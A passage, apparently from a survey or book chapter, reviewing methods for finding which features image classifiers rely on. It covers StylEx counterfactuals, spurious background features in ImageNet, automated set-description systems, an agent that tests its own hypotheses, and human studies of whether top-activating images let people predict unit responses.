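Generating a pair this way simultaneously changes everything that raises the score, so one obvious change can hide the others. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, a Google method designed to change one attribute at a time. It builds on StyleGAN2, a generator in which many of the internal numbers, called style coordinates, each control a single visible property, such as pupil size.

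StylEx trains the generator together with the classifier. An encoder network converts a real photograph into numbers, and the generator must rebuild the photograph from them. Training penalises the generator if the rebuilt image looks different from the original or if the classifier scores it differently. This forces the generator to keep small details that matter to the classifier.

A search program then raises and lowers each style coordinate in many images and records how the classifier's logit changes. It discards any coordinate that increases the logit on average whether it is raised or lowered, and picks the remaining coordinate with the largest average effect. It sets aside the images whose score that coordinate changed substantially, and repeats the search on the rest.

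After seeing one of the resulting attributes in two animations, people identified it in a new one 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. For a classifier of perceived age, everyone who described the top attribute used the word "glasses".

The researchers also changed up to ten attributes in each of 1,000 images and counted how often the predicted class changed.

| Classifier | Generator trained with the classifier | Generator trained without it |
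|---|---|---|
| Swelling of the macula | 100% | 0% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91% | 58% |
| Species of wild cat | 67% | 19% |
| Cats or dogs | 25% | 16% |
| Perceived age | 94% | 93% |
| Perceived gender | 83% | 83% |

Training the generator with the classifier made little difference for faces, but it was essential for retinas. Without it, the generator produced only healthy retinas, so no edit could show signs of disease. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that the researchers needed 40 attributes to change the class of 94% of the images.

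### Eyeliner and X-ray exposure

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied StylEx to eight classifiers of retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists interpreted the attributes StylEx found. Many matched known signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart in abnormal X-rays and spoke-shaped clouding in eyes with cataracts.

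Others pointed to confounders, factors linked to both the image and the diagnosis. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and the same edit raised the predicted chance that the patient was female. The classifier therefore probably relies on eyeliner, although eyeliner has nothing to do with the blood.

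The brightness of an X-ray also affected whether the classifier called it abnormal. The panel suspected that this came from portable machines, which hospitals often use for sicker patients and whose exposure varies more. Lang and colleagues link abnormality to overexposed, darker images in their results, but to underexposure in their abstract and discussion.

For sex, StylEx found an attribute that the earlier retinal studies had not found by examining a network. Making the deeper layer of blood vessels more visible raised the score for "male". Yamashita and colleagues had already measured a similar trait, tessellation. The panel noted that earlier research had suggested the opposite relationship, and proposed that differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation between the men and women in the data might explain the result.

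These explanations are hypotheses from a panel discussion. Unlike Ludwig and Mullainathan, Lang and colleagues did not have outsiders name the attributes independently or rate thousands of real images for them. Combining the two methods would give separate edits and a check on the words people use to describe them.

### What generated pairs fix and what they add

The two faces in a generated pair are alike in most of the incidental ways that real faces differ, which makes them easier to compare. Researchers can also start from any face, including one with an ordinary or borderline score. But generated pairs do not necessarily separate the features a classifier relies on from traits correlated with them. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a survey, describes the mugshot method as changing only the relevant facial features "while holding other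 attributes constant". That is the aim, but a generator may change correlated traits as well.

The boat classifier shows why. Suppose a generator draws three independent numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, from a standard normal distribution and turns them into traits:

water = z₁, mast = z₂, horizon = 0.9z₁ + 0.44z₃.

This reproduces the correlation of 0.9 between water and horizon. The classifier's score is 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂, so the most direct way to raise it by 1 is to raise z₁ by 0.8 and z₂ by 0.6. The new image then has 0.8 more water, 0.6 more mast and 0.72 more horizon, although the classifier ignores the horizon. These changes have the same proportions as the gaps between the top and bottom 1% of real photographs. Any linear generator that reproduces the correlations from independent standard normal numbers gives the same proportions, because each trait changes in proportion to its covariance with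 the score. Comparing the original image with the new one therefore removes the accidental differences but keeps the correlated ones.

If the generator had a separate number for the horizon, the program could leave the horizon unchanged. StylEx searches for such numbers, but they may not exist for every trait.

Newer image generators that follow written instructions can change several things at once even more obviously. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) used one to make people in photographs look innocent or criminal, and a classifier could separate the two sets of images with about 97% accuracy. But the generator had added police placards and mugshot backgrounds to the "criminal" versions, which could explain the result without any change to the face. The paper then used a revised instruction that forbade these additions. The generator also refused 79.3% of requests to make a person look Black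 and criminal, compared with 17.3% for Black and innocent, so many pairs would have been missing one version.

Lang and colleagues warn that large edits can produce unrealistic images, and a classifier's score for such an image may reveal little about how it treats real ones. They also found changes that experts could see but not describe. Their method works best on images taken in a standard way, such as X-rays, and has difficulty with varied backgrounds and poses. It is harder to notice when a generator leaves out a feature. If it never draws scars, for example, no pair will show that the network relies on them.

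*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) uses diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, to better preserve a person's identity and the background. It also measures unwanted changes. One check runs the program with no change requested and compares the result with the original. Another makes a change, reverses it and measures how far the image is from where it started. Both can expose an imprecise generator, but neither would detect the horizon problem, because if the horizon lengthens along with the water, reversing the change shortens it again.

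The choice of starting image also matters. In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, Ha and Bender (2025) generated altered images for models that predict a quantity instead of a class, and found that the features that changed depended on the predicted value. Likewise, for the constructed classifier that uses the mast only in close cases, the mast would rarely change in pairs made from the highest-scoring photographs.

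## ImageNet classifiers and the backgrounds they use

Object classifiers are easier to check than classifiers of retinas or mugshots, because anyone can tell a hummingbird apart from its feeder. Most work on object classifiers uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images per class. Many of the objects usually appear in their own typical surroundings, so a network can learn to rely on water to recognise ducks and still do well on test images from the same collection.

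In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a trait spurious if it tends to appear with an object but is not part of it, and core if it is always part of the object. Fingers, for example, are a spurious trait for the class "band aid". A separate test is needed to show whether a classifier relies on a spurious trait.

### Labelling units by their top images

Singla and Feizi ranked images by the activations of units inside a network. In the last layer before the logits, their network, a ResNet-50, has 2,048 units, and each class's logit is a weighted sum of their activations plus a constant. The importance of a unit for a class is

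average activation on images that the network assigns to the class × the unit's weight in that class's logit.

They used a network trained to withstand small image changes designed to fool it, because the units of such networks more often respond to things people can recognise. They chose 232 classes on which either this network or a standard one was especially accurate or inaccurate, and kept the five most important units for each, giving 1,160 class-unit pairs.

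For each pair, workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk saw the five images that activated the unit most, out of those the network had assigned to the class. Each image came with a heat map and an amplified version, which a program had altered to raise the activation further. These extra pictures help when the top images share several things. For one unit, the heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the amplified version showed that the unit responded to the wires. The workers relied mostly on the heat maps, mentioning the highlighted regions more than 1,200 times in their written reasons and the amplified images 29 times.

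The workers decided whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five of the 205 workers judged each pair, and the majority answer counted. They placed 160 of the 1,160 units outside the main object, and the 160 units came from 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were outside the main object.

Singla and Feizi first counted a trait as spurious if the object would still be recognisable without it. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, so Singla and Feizi instead asked what is part of the object.

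Five images give little evidence of how a unit responds to the rest of a class. For each of the 160 units, Singla and Feizi therefore took the 65 training images of the class that activated it most, about 5% of the class. In a second survey, workers compared the first five of these with the last five. For 152 of the 160 units, most workers said the heat maps highlighted the same thing in both groups. The label therefore usually holds for about the top 65 images, but nobody checked the other 95% of the class, where the unit may respond to something else.

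### Adding noise to the background

To test whether classifiers use these regions, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the highlighted parts of the 65 images and measured how much accuracy a standard ResNet-50 lost. They used noise instead of black patches because a network that has never seen black patches might fail on them for that reason alone.

The clearest case is the drake, a male duck, which the network normally recognised 95.4% of the time. Noise in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered that accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 points for noise in a core region, such as the bird's head.

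Other classes varied widely. The table shows six units that the workers had placed outside the object.

| Class | Accuracy on the class | Points lost when noise covers the spurious region |
|---|---|---|
| Wok | 71.1% | 46.2 |
| Rock beauty (a reef fish) | 96.3% | 32.3 |
| Hippopotamus | 97.8% | 27.7 |
| Black swan | 98.8% | 4.6 |
| Red-breasted merganser (a duck) | 97.2% | 3.1 |
| Bullet train | 98.1% | 1.5 |

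With 65 images, 1.5 points is one image. The bullet-train unit was the most important one for its class in the network that supplied the units, yet noise in its region barely affected the standard network. The hippopotamus, the swan and the merganser share a unit, but the loss for the hippopotamus was six times that for the swan. Neither a unit's top images nor the workers' labels would have shown these differences.

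In 34 of the 93 classes, noise in some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise in some core region. This criterion is lenient because it is based on the most favourable pair from five regions. On average across all classes, noise in the core regions lowered the accuracy of four standard networks about as much as noise in the spurious regions did.

Noise also leaves the water visible, and a soft heat map can cover part of the duck. Larger regions receive more noise, although Singla and Feizi found similar results when they made the amounts roughly equal. They say their method may miss traits that have no particular location in the image, such as a person's gender. It probably misses others too, because they found more spurious units at the fourth and fifth ranks of importance than at the first three and did not look beyond the fifth.

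In a follow-up that leaves the images unaltered, *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang and Moayeri (2022) sorted the images of each class by how strongly they activated the class's spurious units, then compared a classifier's accuracy on the highest- and lowest-ranked images. Across 89 models, the same classes tended to have large accuracy gaps, which suggests that the training images cause them. But a duck photographed away from water may also be harder to recognise because it is flying or partly hidden, so the gap can overstate how much the classifier relies on water.

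### Photographs without the object

A photograph of a bird feeder with no bird is a stronger test, because nothing in it should lead the classifier to predict "hummingbird". In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched for such photographs. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to produce the class prediction without the object.

They began with directions instead of single neurons. For each class, they multiplied the last layer's activations by the weights in the class's logit, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the class's training images varied most. The logit is then a constant plus a contribution from each direction, so they could rank images by how much each direction adds to it. For hummingbirds, one direction corresponded to a feeder, which is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images.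 None of the five most important neurons for the class in the network that Singla and Feizi used corresponded to a feeder.

Hoyt and Owen's ranking of handbags showed that the main variation within a class can have little to do with the prediction. To reduce this problem, Neuhaus and colleagues synthesised an image for each of the 128 directions with the most variation, starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to increase that direction's contribution. They kept the ten directions whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class.

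A researcher then looked at the ten synthesised images, the five top training images for each direction and their heat maps. The researcher counted a direction as spurious if its synthesised image mainly showed something other than the object, the same thing appeared in all five training images, and the heat maps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. Each class took about 45 seconds, and the whole of ImageNet about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

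For several of these features, the researchers sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, another public collection, by the direction's contribution. They examined the top 625 that their network assigned to the class and kept those that three other networks also assigned to that class even though the object was not shown. This left 77 photographs for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car". Many of the hummingbird photographs showed red flowers. OpenImages has few photographs of hummingbird feeders, so they found more on Flickr.

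All four networks classified feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, but the networks still predicted "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Ordinary test accuracy would not reveal the errors on feeders, because the test set contains few empty ones. The networks also often mistook fountains with a jet of water for fireboats, which test accuracy would reveal because "fountain" is a class.

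These photographs show that the bird is unnecessary, but they do not completely isolate the feeder. A feeder usually hangs in a garden, among leaves and flowers that may also add to the score. The researchers also kept only photographs that the networks got wrong, so 77 does not measure how often a network mistakes a feeder for a hummingbird. Measuring that would require feeder photographs chosen without looking at the predictions.

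Neuhaus and colleagues then built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 features. For each class, they calculated the AUC, which measures how well a classifier's probability for that class separates real examples from photographs showing only the spurious feature. A classifier that ignored the feature should have an AUC close to 1.

| Classifier | Average AUC | AUC after the correction |
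|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used to find the features | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet only | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5, trained on ImageNet only | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on a larger set | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| BEiT-L/16, first trained on a larger set | 0.921 | 0.927 |

The ResNet-50 ranks a photograph without the object above a real example in 37% of pairs. Each photograph had to fool at least two of four networks to be selected, and the ResNet-50 was one of the four, so the test probably exaggerates its weakness compared with the other networks tested. The larger training set has about 21,000 classes, including bird feeders and eucalyptus, so training on it rewards a network for distinguishing a feeder from a hummingbird.

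The correction, called SpuFix, removes a spurious direction's contribution to the logit whenever that contribution is positive. This tests the direction inside the network, much as editing an image tests a feature in the input. With SpuFix, the ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute several of the new errors to classes such as "puck", where cropping often removes the object and the network had used the background to classify the image correctly.

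Graffiti on a freight car also shows how the choice of units limits what a study can find. Singla and Feizi's questionnaire used it as an example of something that is not part of the object, but Neuhaus and colleagues report that *Salient ImageNet* has no spurious feature for that class. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) studies freight cars and hummingbirds again in a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, and replaces the human labels with two measurements. The connection weights between internal features indicate how much the network relies on each feature, and activations on images from several collections indicate how often the feature accompanies the object. Features that the network relies on heavily but that rarely accompany the object may be spurious. The method also finds features that often accompany the object but the network does not rely on, like the horizon in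 the boat classifier.

### Describing the difference between two sets of images

People can compare rows of five images, but not thousands. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces VisDiff, a system that automates the comparison in two stages.

VisDiff first takes 20 random images from each set, and an image-captioning model describes each one in a sentence. The language model GPT-4 uses the captions to propose differences between the sets, such as "people posing for a picture". VisDiff repeats this with other samples to collect more proposals.

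The second stage tests each proposal on all the images. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, scores every image against the proposed description. VisDiff ranks the proposals by how well these scores separate the two sets, measured by AUC, and drops differences that are not statistically significant. The right description therefore only has to be among the proposals from the small sample, and patterns that arise by chance among 40 images should mostly disappear in the full sets.

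To measure how often VisDiff finds the right difference, the researchers built 187 pairs of image sets whose main difference they knew. For the hardest group, they searched the web for phrases such as "people practicing yoga in a mountainous setting" and "people meditating in a mountainous setting". VisDiff's first answer scored 61%, and the best of its first five answers scored 80%. In the easiest group, with differences such as dogs and cats in a park, the figures were 88% and 99%. GPT-4 graded the answers, with half credit for partly correct ones.

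Real groups are less pure than these sets. When the researchers swapped 30% of the images between the two sets in each hard pair, the score of the first answer fell from 63% to 49%. VisDiff also cannot propose a difference that no caption mentions. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) replaced the captions with more detailed descriptions of each set and got better results in five of six comparisons.

VisDiff could describe a classifier's highest- and lowest-scoring images, although Dunlap and colleagues did not use it that way. Their closest experiment compared the quarter of an image collection that people remembered best with the quarter they remembered worst. The memorable images more often showed people, close-ups and humorous scenes, and the forgettable ones landscapes and cities.

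They also compared images that two ResNets had both misclassified with ones they had classified correctly. The top descriptions concerned people, for example "people interacting with objects". To check this, they used an object detector to divide images into those with and without a person, within classes that had similar numbers of both. Accuracy on images with a person was 2.7 points lower for one network and 3.6 points lower for the other. This confirms the difference, but the networks are not necessarily reacting to people as such, because a person may also hide part of the object or take up space in the picture.

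Ranking descriptions by how well they separate two groups can also favour correlated traits. For the boat classifier, VisDiff would rank the horizon above the mast. *SPELUNKA* (2026) lists the possible traits more systematically. A language model extracts every object, descriptor and setting from the captions, and the system merges synonyms such as "tv" and "television". It then looks for unexpected correlations between each trait and the answers of a model that handles both images and text. This makes missing a trait less likely, but the correlations do not show which traits the model relies on.

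### An agent that tests its own explanations

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) added the missing experiments. Its system, SAIA, is an agent in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, writes and runs code to find out which traits raise a classifier's score for an object.

The agent can retrieve the 15 ImageNet images with the highest scores. It can also generate images from a description, edit existing ones, score any image with the classifier and request a summary of what several images share. It forms hypotheses from the top images, for instance that a suit classifier gives higher scores to images with corporate settings. It tests each hypothesis by editing or generating images in which only the relevant trait is supposed to change, and revises its hypotheses based on the new scores until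 it settles on one.

A second stage checks the conclusion on new images. A separate copy of the language model writes ten descriptions of images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All 20 include the object, but only the first ten include the trait. An image generator produces the pictures, and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, the agent examines the failures and starts again, for up to ten rounds. Most runs stop after two to four rounds.

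In one run, the agent first concluded that a teddy bear classifier gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. In the new images, bears scored highest when a child was playing with them, whether or not they were in a classroom. The agent then narrowed its hypothesis to interaction with a child. It had probably inferred the role of the classroom from the top images because children and teddy bears often appear together there.

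Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 artificial classifiers, each built to favour a known trait. Each one combines an existing object detector with a second model that detects the trait. A bird classifier built to favour beaches, for example, gives its full score to a bird on a beach and a lower score to a bird elsewhere. The traits fall into 18 categories, including the object's colour or material, its setting, what is happening to it, and the age or gender of the person with it. Some classifiers reverse familiar stereotypes, such as one that scores aprons higher when men wear them.

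This benchmark is a more realistic version of the boat formula because it uses real images, and the answer is still known. But every planted preference can be described in a few words, so the benchmark cannot show whether the agent would find a feature like those in the retinal photographs, which specialists had trouble describing.

### How far the top images go

Li and colleagues compared the agent with three simpler methods. The first only described the top images, as an earlier system called MILAN does. The second, based on a system called MAIA, generated and edited images to test its hypotheses but did not check its final conclusion. The third ran ten copies of the MAIA-style agent and kept the best answer.

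The main measure was how well each explanation predicted a classifier's scores on 20 new generated images. The full agent did better than all three alternatives, for both strong and weak preferences, and its explanations improved from round to round. However, this measure closely resembles the check the agent uses to revise its answer, so it favours the agent over methods without such a check. The ten-copy method still did worse than the full agent, even though it used the measure to choose its answer.

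For a more independent comparison, GPT-4 read the true preference and chose which of two explanations was closer to it. For strong preferences, it chose the full agent's explanation 59% to 62% of the time, depending on which method the agent was compared with. This is a modest advantage, since equally good explanations would give 50%. The figure would be 60% if the two methods did equally well on 80% of classifiers and the agent did better on the other 20%. Top images alone may therefore be enough for many simple preferences, such as a bird on a beach.

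Extreme inputs are less likely to suffice when a classifier depends on two traits. Li and colleagues built ten more classifiers, five that gave a full score only if both traits were present and five that gave a full score if either was present. On these classifiers, they compared only the two agents that run experiments.

| Classifier's rule | Full agent found both traits | MAIA-style agent found both traits |
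|---|---|---|
| Both traits required | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Either trait sufficient | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In four of the five cases where both traits were required, the MAIA-style agent stopped after finding one of them. The final check catches this error because, if a classifier requires a wooden bench on a beach, some images of wooden benches elsewhere will get low scores that the description "prefers wooden benches" cannot explain.

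Editing one trait at a time can mislead when a classifier accepts either of two traits. For example, a wooden bench on a beach still scores high after someone changes only the wood to metal or only the beach to a city, because the other trait remains. Someone making these edits would conclude that the classifier uses neither trait. Adding either trait to a metal bench in a city would raise the score, so it makes sense to edit low-scoring images too, but the agent's retrieval tool returns only the highest-scoring ones. Li and colleagues suggest another reason the agent misses traits, which is that it stops looking after finding one. For this classifier, the agent concluded that the preference was for "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings".

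The agent also did worse on preferences that reversed stereotypes. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the language model tends to look for stereotypical preferences. The image generator is biased too. When asked for a person wearing a tie, it almost always drew a man. When the researchers strengthened this bias, the agent still found that a tie classifier preferred men, but it needed more rounds because its comparison images also showed men. Generated pairs of faces have the same problem with correlated traits, but here the agent could ask for a woman and try again.

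### Results on existing models

Li and colleagues also applied the agent to CLIP and to YOLOv8, a model that detects objects in traffic scenes. The agent reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also reported that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and detects cyclists better from behind or at an angle. The researchers then selected real photographs with and without each trait and scored them.

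| Object | Generated images: with trait / without | Real photographs: with trait / without |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Wine glass (CLIP) | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Biker (YOLOv8) | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The direction is the same in every row, as the researchers point out, but the sizes differ. In real photographs, the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02 for teachers and from 0.06 to 0.01 for wine glasses, but it doubles for pedestrians. A real pedestrian on a crosswalk may also be closer to the camera or easier to see than one elsewhere, which would increase the gap even if the crosswalk itself had no effect. Covering the crosswalk in the same photographs would separate these explanations.

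Several systems from 2026 combine proposals with tests in similar ways, including *UNMASK* (2026) for text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns that appear often but should not matter to the task. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, so nobody has to judge whether the pattern is present. A second language model then edits texts to test whether the classifier relies on the pattern. SAIA, which works with photographs, instead depends on an image generator to depict the trait correctly. When the researchers made half of its image requests return unrelated pictures, the agent recognised the problem in 80% of the affected trials.

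*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) distinguishes whether a network needs a unit from whether a description of that unit, such as "responds to water", is correct. Switching the unit off tests only the first, so the method checks the description itself and considers more than the unit's top-activating images.

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the approach to neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, using computer models that predict each neuron's response. It describes the images that excite a neuron most and those that suppress it most, turns the descriptions into hypotheses, and generates new images to test them. The tests use the computer model, so confirming that the neuron responds the same way requires recordings from the animal.

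## Can people predict a unit's response from its extreme images?

Singla and Feizi's workers labelled units by looking at their top-activating images, which assumes that those images show what a unit responds to. Other researchers have tested this assumption by asking people to use such images to predict how a unit will respond to new ones. People are good at recognising another extreme image, but much worse at comparing less extreme images or predicting how covering part of an image will change the unit's response.

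### Recognising another extreme image

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such experiment on units in the middle layers of GoogLeNet, an image network. Each unit was a channel, and they averaged its activation over the whole image.

In each trial, one side of the screen shows a participant nine images that activate a unit most, and the other side shows nine that activate it least. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's ranking. The participant picks the one they think also activates the unit strongly and rates their confidence from 1 to 3, with no time limit. The program then shows the right answer. In this design, which psychologists call a two-alternative forced choice, guessing is right 50% of the time.

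Ten people familiar with convolutional networks tried to predict the responses of 45 units. They were right 92% of the time when the reference images were real photographs, and 82% of the time when they were synthesised images optimised to activate the unit. With no reference images, they were close to chance. Their correct answers were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with real photographs than with synthesised images.

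A second experiment, with 80 units and 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and people without expertise. People shown a single top image were 73% accurate if it was real and 64% accurate if it was synthesised. With nine images from each end, accuracy was 91% for real images and 72% for synthesised ones.

The synthesised images activated the units about ten times as strongly as the real ones but were not more informative. They looked less natural, which may have made them harder to compare with photographs. When the researchers stopped the optimisation early, so that the activations matched those of real photographs, the images showed almost nothing meaningful.

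For the easiest units, the two sets of reference images differed in an obvious way, such as dogs versus humans. For other units, Borowski and colleagues say they were surprised that participants chose correctly. They designed the test to measure the best possible performance, so every real image in the main experiment came from the 110 that activated the unit most or the 110 that activated it least, out of 50,000. They warned that less extreme test images might give different results.

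Participants can also choose correctly without knowing which feature the unit responds to. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top images would probably show birds, so a participant who thought the unit responded to beaks would usually pick the same photograph as one who thought it responded to feathers. Participants can pass the test by noticing a correlated trait, just as they could recognise another high-scoring photograph for the boat classifier by its horizon.

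### Larger networks and more training data

The 2023 study repeated the forced-choice task online for 767 units from nine networks, with about 30 participants per unit. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

With real reference images, accuracy was about 80% for every network. Zimmermann and colleagues had decided that a difference of at least ten percentage points would matter in practice, and they found no difference that large between the networks. The newest networks did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Accuracy was lower than the 92% in the first experiment, but the participants, units and images also differed.

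Participants could partly tell when they were right. Their more confident answers were more often correct for almost all networks when they saw real images, but for at most two networks when they saw synthesised ones.

### Less extreme test images

For two of the networks, a standard ResNet-50 and one trained on the larger collection, Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder by choosing less extreme test photographs. They still took the reference images from the very ends of the ranking. At the first difficulty level, the strongly activating test photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so it activated the unit more than 99% of images did. At the next two levels, it came from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

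Accuracy with real reference images dropped sharply at the first level and kept falling as the test became harder. With synthesised reference images, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. The units people found easiest in the original test did not necessarily stay easy.

A photograph at the 99th percentile is still unusual, but far less so than the original test images. About 12,800 of the 1.28 million training images activate the unit more strongly than that photograph does, while the original test images came from about the top 200.

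Some of the fall would occur even if people understood the unit equally well at every level, because the two test photographs become more alike in activation. Suppose that activations follow a bell curve, and that a participant estimates each photograph's activation with the same amount of random error at every level. If the participant is right 83% of the time in the original test, as people were for ResNet-50, the expected results are:

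| Positions of the two test photographs | Distance in standard deviations | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Among the top and bottom 200 of 1.28 million | 7.2 | 83% (assumed) |
| 99th and 1st percentiles | 4.7 | 73% |
| 95th and 5th percentiles | 3.3 | 67% |
| 85th and 15th percentiles | 2.1 | 61% |
| Two photographs chosen at random | varies | 56% |

These figures are calculated by assuming that activations follow a bell curve, which real activations may not. They show that a score of 83% on extreme images implies little about ordinary ones. This participant's estimates would have a correlation of only about 0.18 with the true activations. The 56% is untested because nobody in these experiments had to rank two photographs from the middle of the range.

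The other possibility is that a unit responds to different things at high and moderate activations, in which case the reference images would mislead people about the harder pairs. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this in 15 GoogLeNet units. If a separate kind of image produced the highest activations, the distribution of activations might have a second peak at the top. They found a single peak that tapered off smoothly and concluded that the harder test was fair.

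This check can miss the problem. In the constructed example of the rare watermark, the distribution of scores also has a single peak and falls steadily towards the highest scores, even though the watermark appears in most of the very highest-scoring images and almost nowhere else.

The experiments tested units rather than class scores, so they provide only indirect evidence about decision boundaries. Two inputs on either side of a boundary can have almost the same score, and in the calculation above, accuracy falls to 50% as the distance between the two photographs shrinks to zero. Someone who knows a classifier only from its extreme examples would therefore probably do little better than chance at judging which side of the boundary a close case falls on.

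However, an input that is borderline for the classifier may still be extreme for some of its units. A plate with both sushi and sashimi could strongly activate some units that count towards sushi and others that count towards sashimi. The top images of those units might then show why the decision is close, but not which class wins.

### Passing the test by elimination

Some of Borowski's participants said they looked for the wrong answer first. If one photograph clearly resembled the least activating images, they chose the other. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) object in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can therefore pass the forced-choice task without understanding what activates a unit.

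To test this, the researchers kept the least activating reference images but replaced the most activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, at about position 25,000 of 50,000. These middle images contain little or no information about what activates the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

In the original task, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ViT-B/32 scored about 27 points above its new baseline and ResNet-50 about 23 points above its own, which reverses their order. This reversal is not certain, because each baseline has a margin of error of about two points and the original scores have their own margins. Still, the experiment shows that 50% is the wrong baseline for judging how much the top images help.

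Knowing what a unit does not respond to is still knowledge about the unit, and it helps in this task because the wrong answer always comes from the bottom of the ranking. If both photographs came from the middle, neither might resemble the bottom images, and elimination would be of little use.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict how a change to an image affects a unit's activation. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit and covered part of each with a plain square 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy that activated the unit more.

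This is closer to testing for a relied-on feature. In the feather example, a participant who thought the unit responded to beaks would now choose wrongly if one square covered the beak and the other the feathers.

Each of the five conditions had fifty online participants. One group saw real top images, one saw synthesised images and one saw a mixture. A fourth saw real images with everything blurred except the most important patch, and the last had no reference images. The researchers also calculated how well simple rules would do without knowledge of the unit.

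| Basis for the choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants without reference images | 60% |
| Rule: choose the copy that shows more of the main object | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square covers the more uniform area | 63% |
| Participants with reference images of any kind | 66–68% |

With the reference images, people were therefore six to eight points more accurate than with the photograph alone, and at most five points more accurate than the simple rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines an explanation's usefulness as this kind of gain, the chance of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the chance without it. In Borowski's experiment the gain was about 40 points, though some of it may be due to elimination.

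Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the participants' scores, because two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only one to six points higher. The square may be part of the problem, since a fixed shape may cover only part of the feature or cover other things with it. Accuracy varied between units, and for one unit people did clearly worse than chance.

This test also uses extremes, because the photograph is one of those that activate the unit most strongly, and the two positions of the square are those with the largest and smallest effects on the activation. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies, so people would probably do worse with two squares placed at random. The researchers did not try the same edits on photographs with moderate activations. An edit can have a different effect on those photographs, as it does in the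 constructed classifier that uses the mast only in close cases.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. To avoid this cost, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, replaces the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

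The program calculates the average similarity, *s*, between each test photograph and each set of reference images. If q⁺ and q⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating test photographs, and E⁺ and E⁻ are the most and least activating reference images, the probability of a correct choice is

*p* = σ(α × {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]}).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant that the researchers set using 5% of the units already tested on people. The probability *p* is high when the strong photograph looks more like the top images and the weak one looks more like the bottom images. The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs.

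These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. Random variation in the human answers would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to pick the 42 untested units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each of two networks, and tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the units with the highest scores and worst on those with the lowest.

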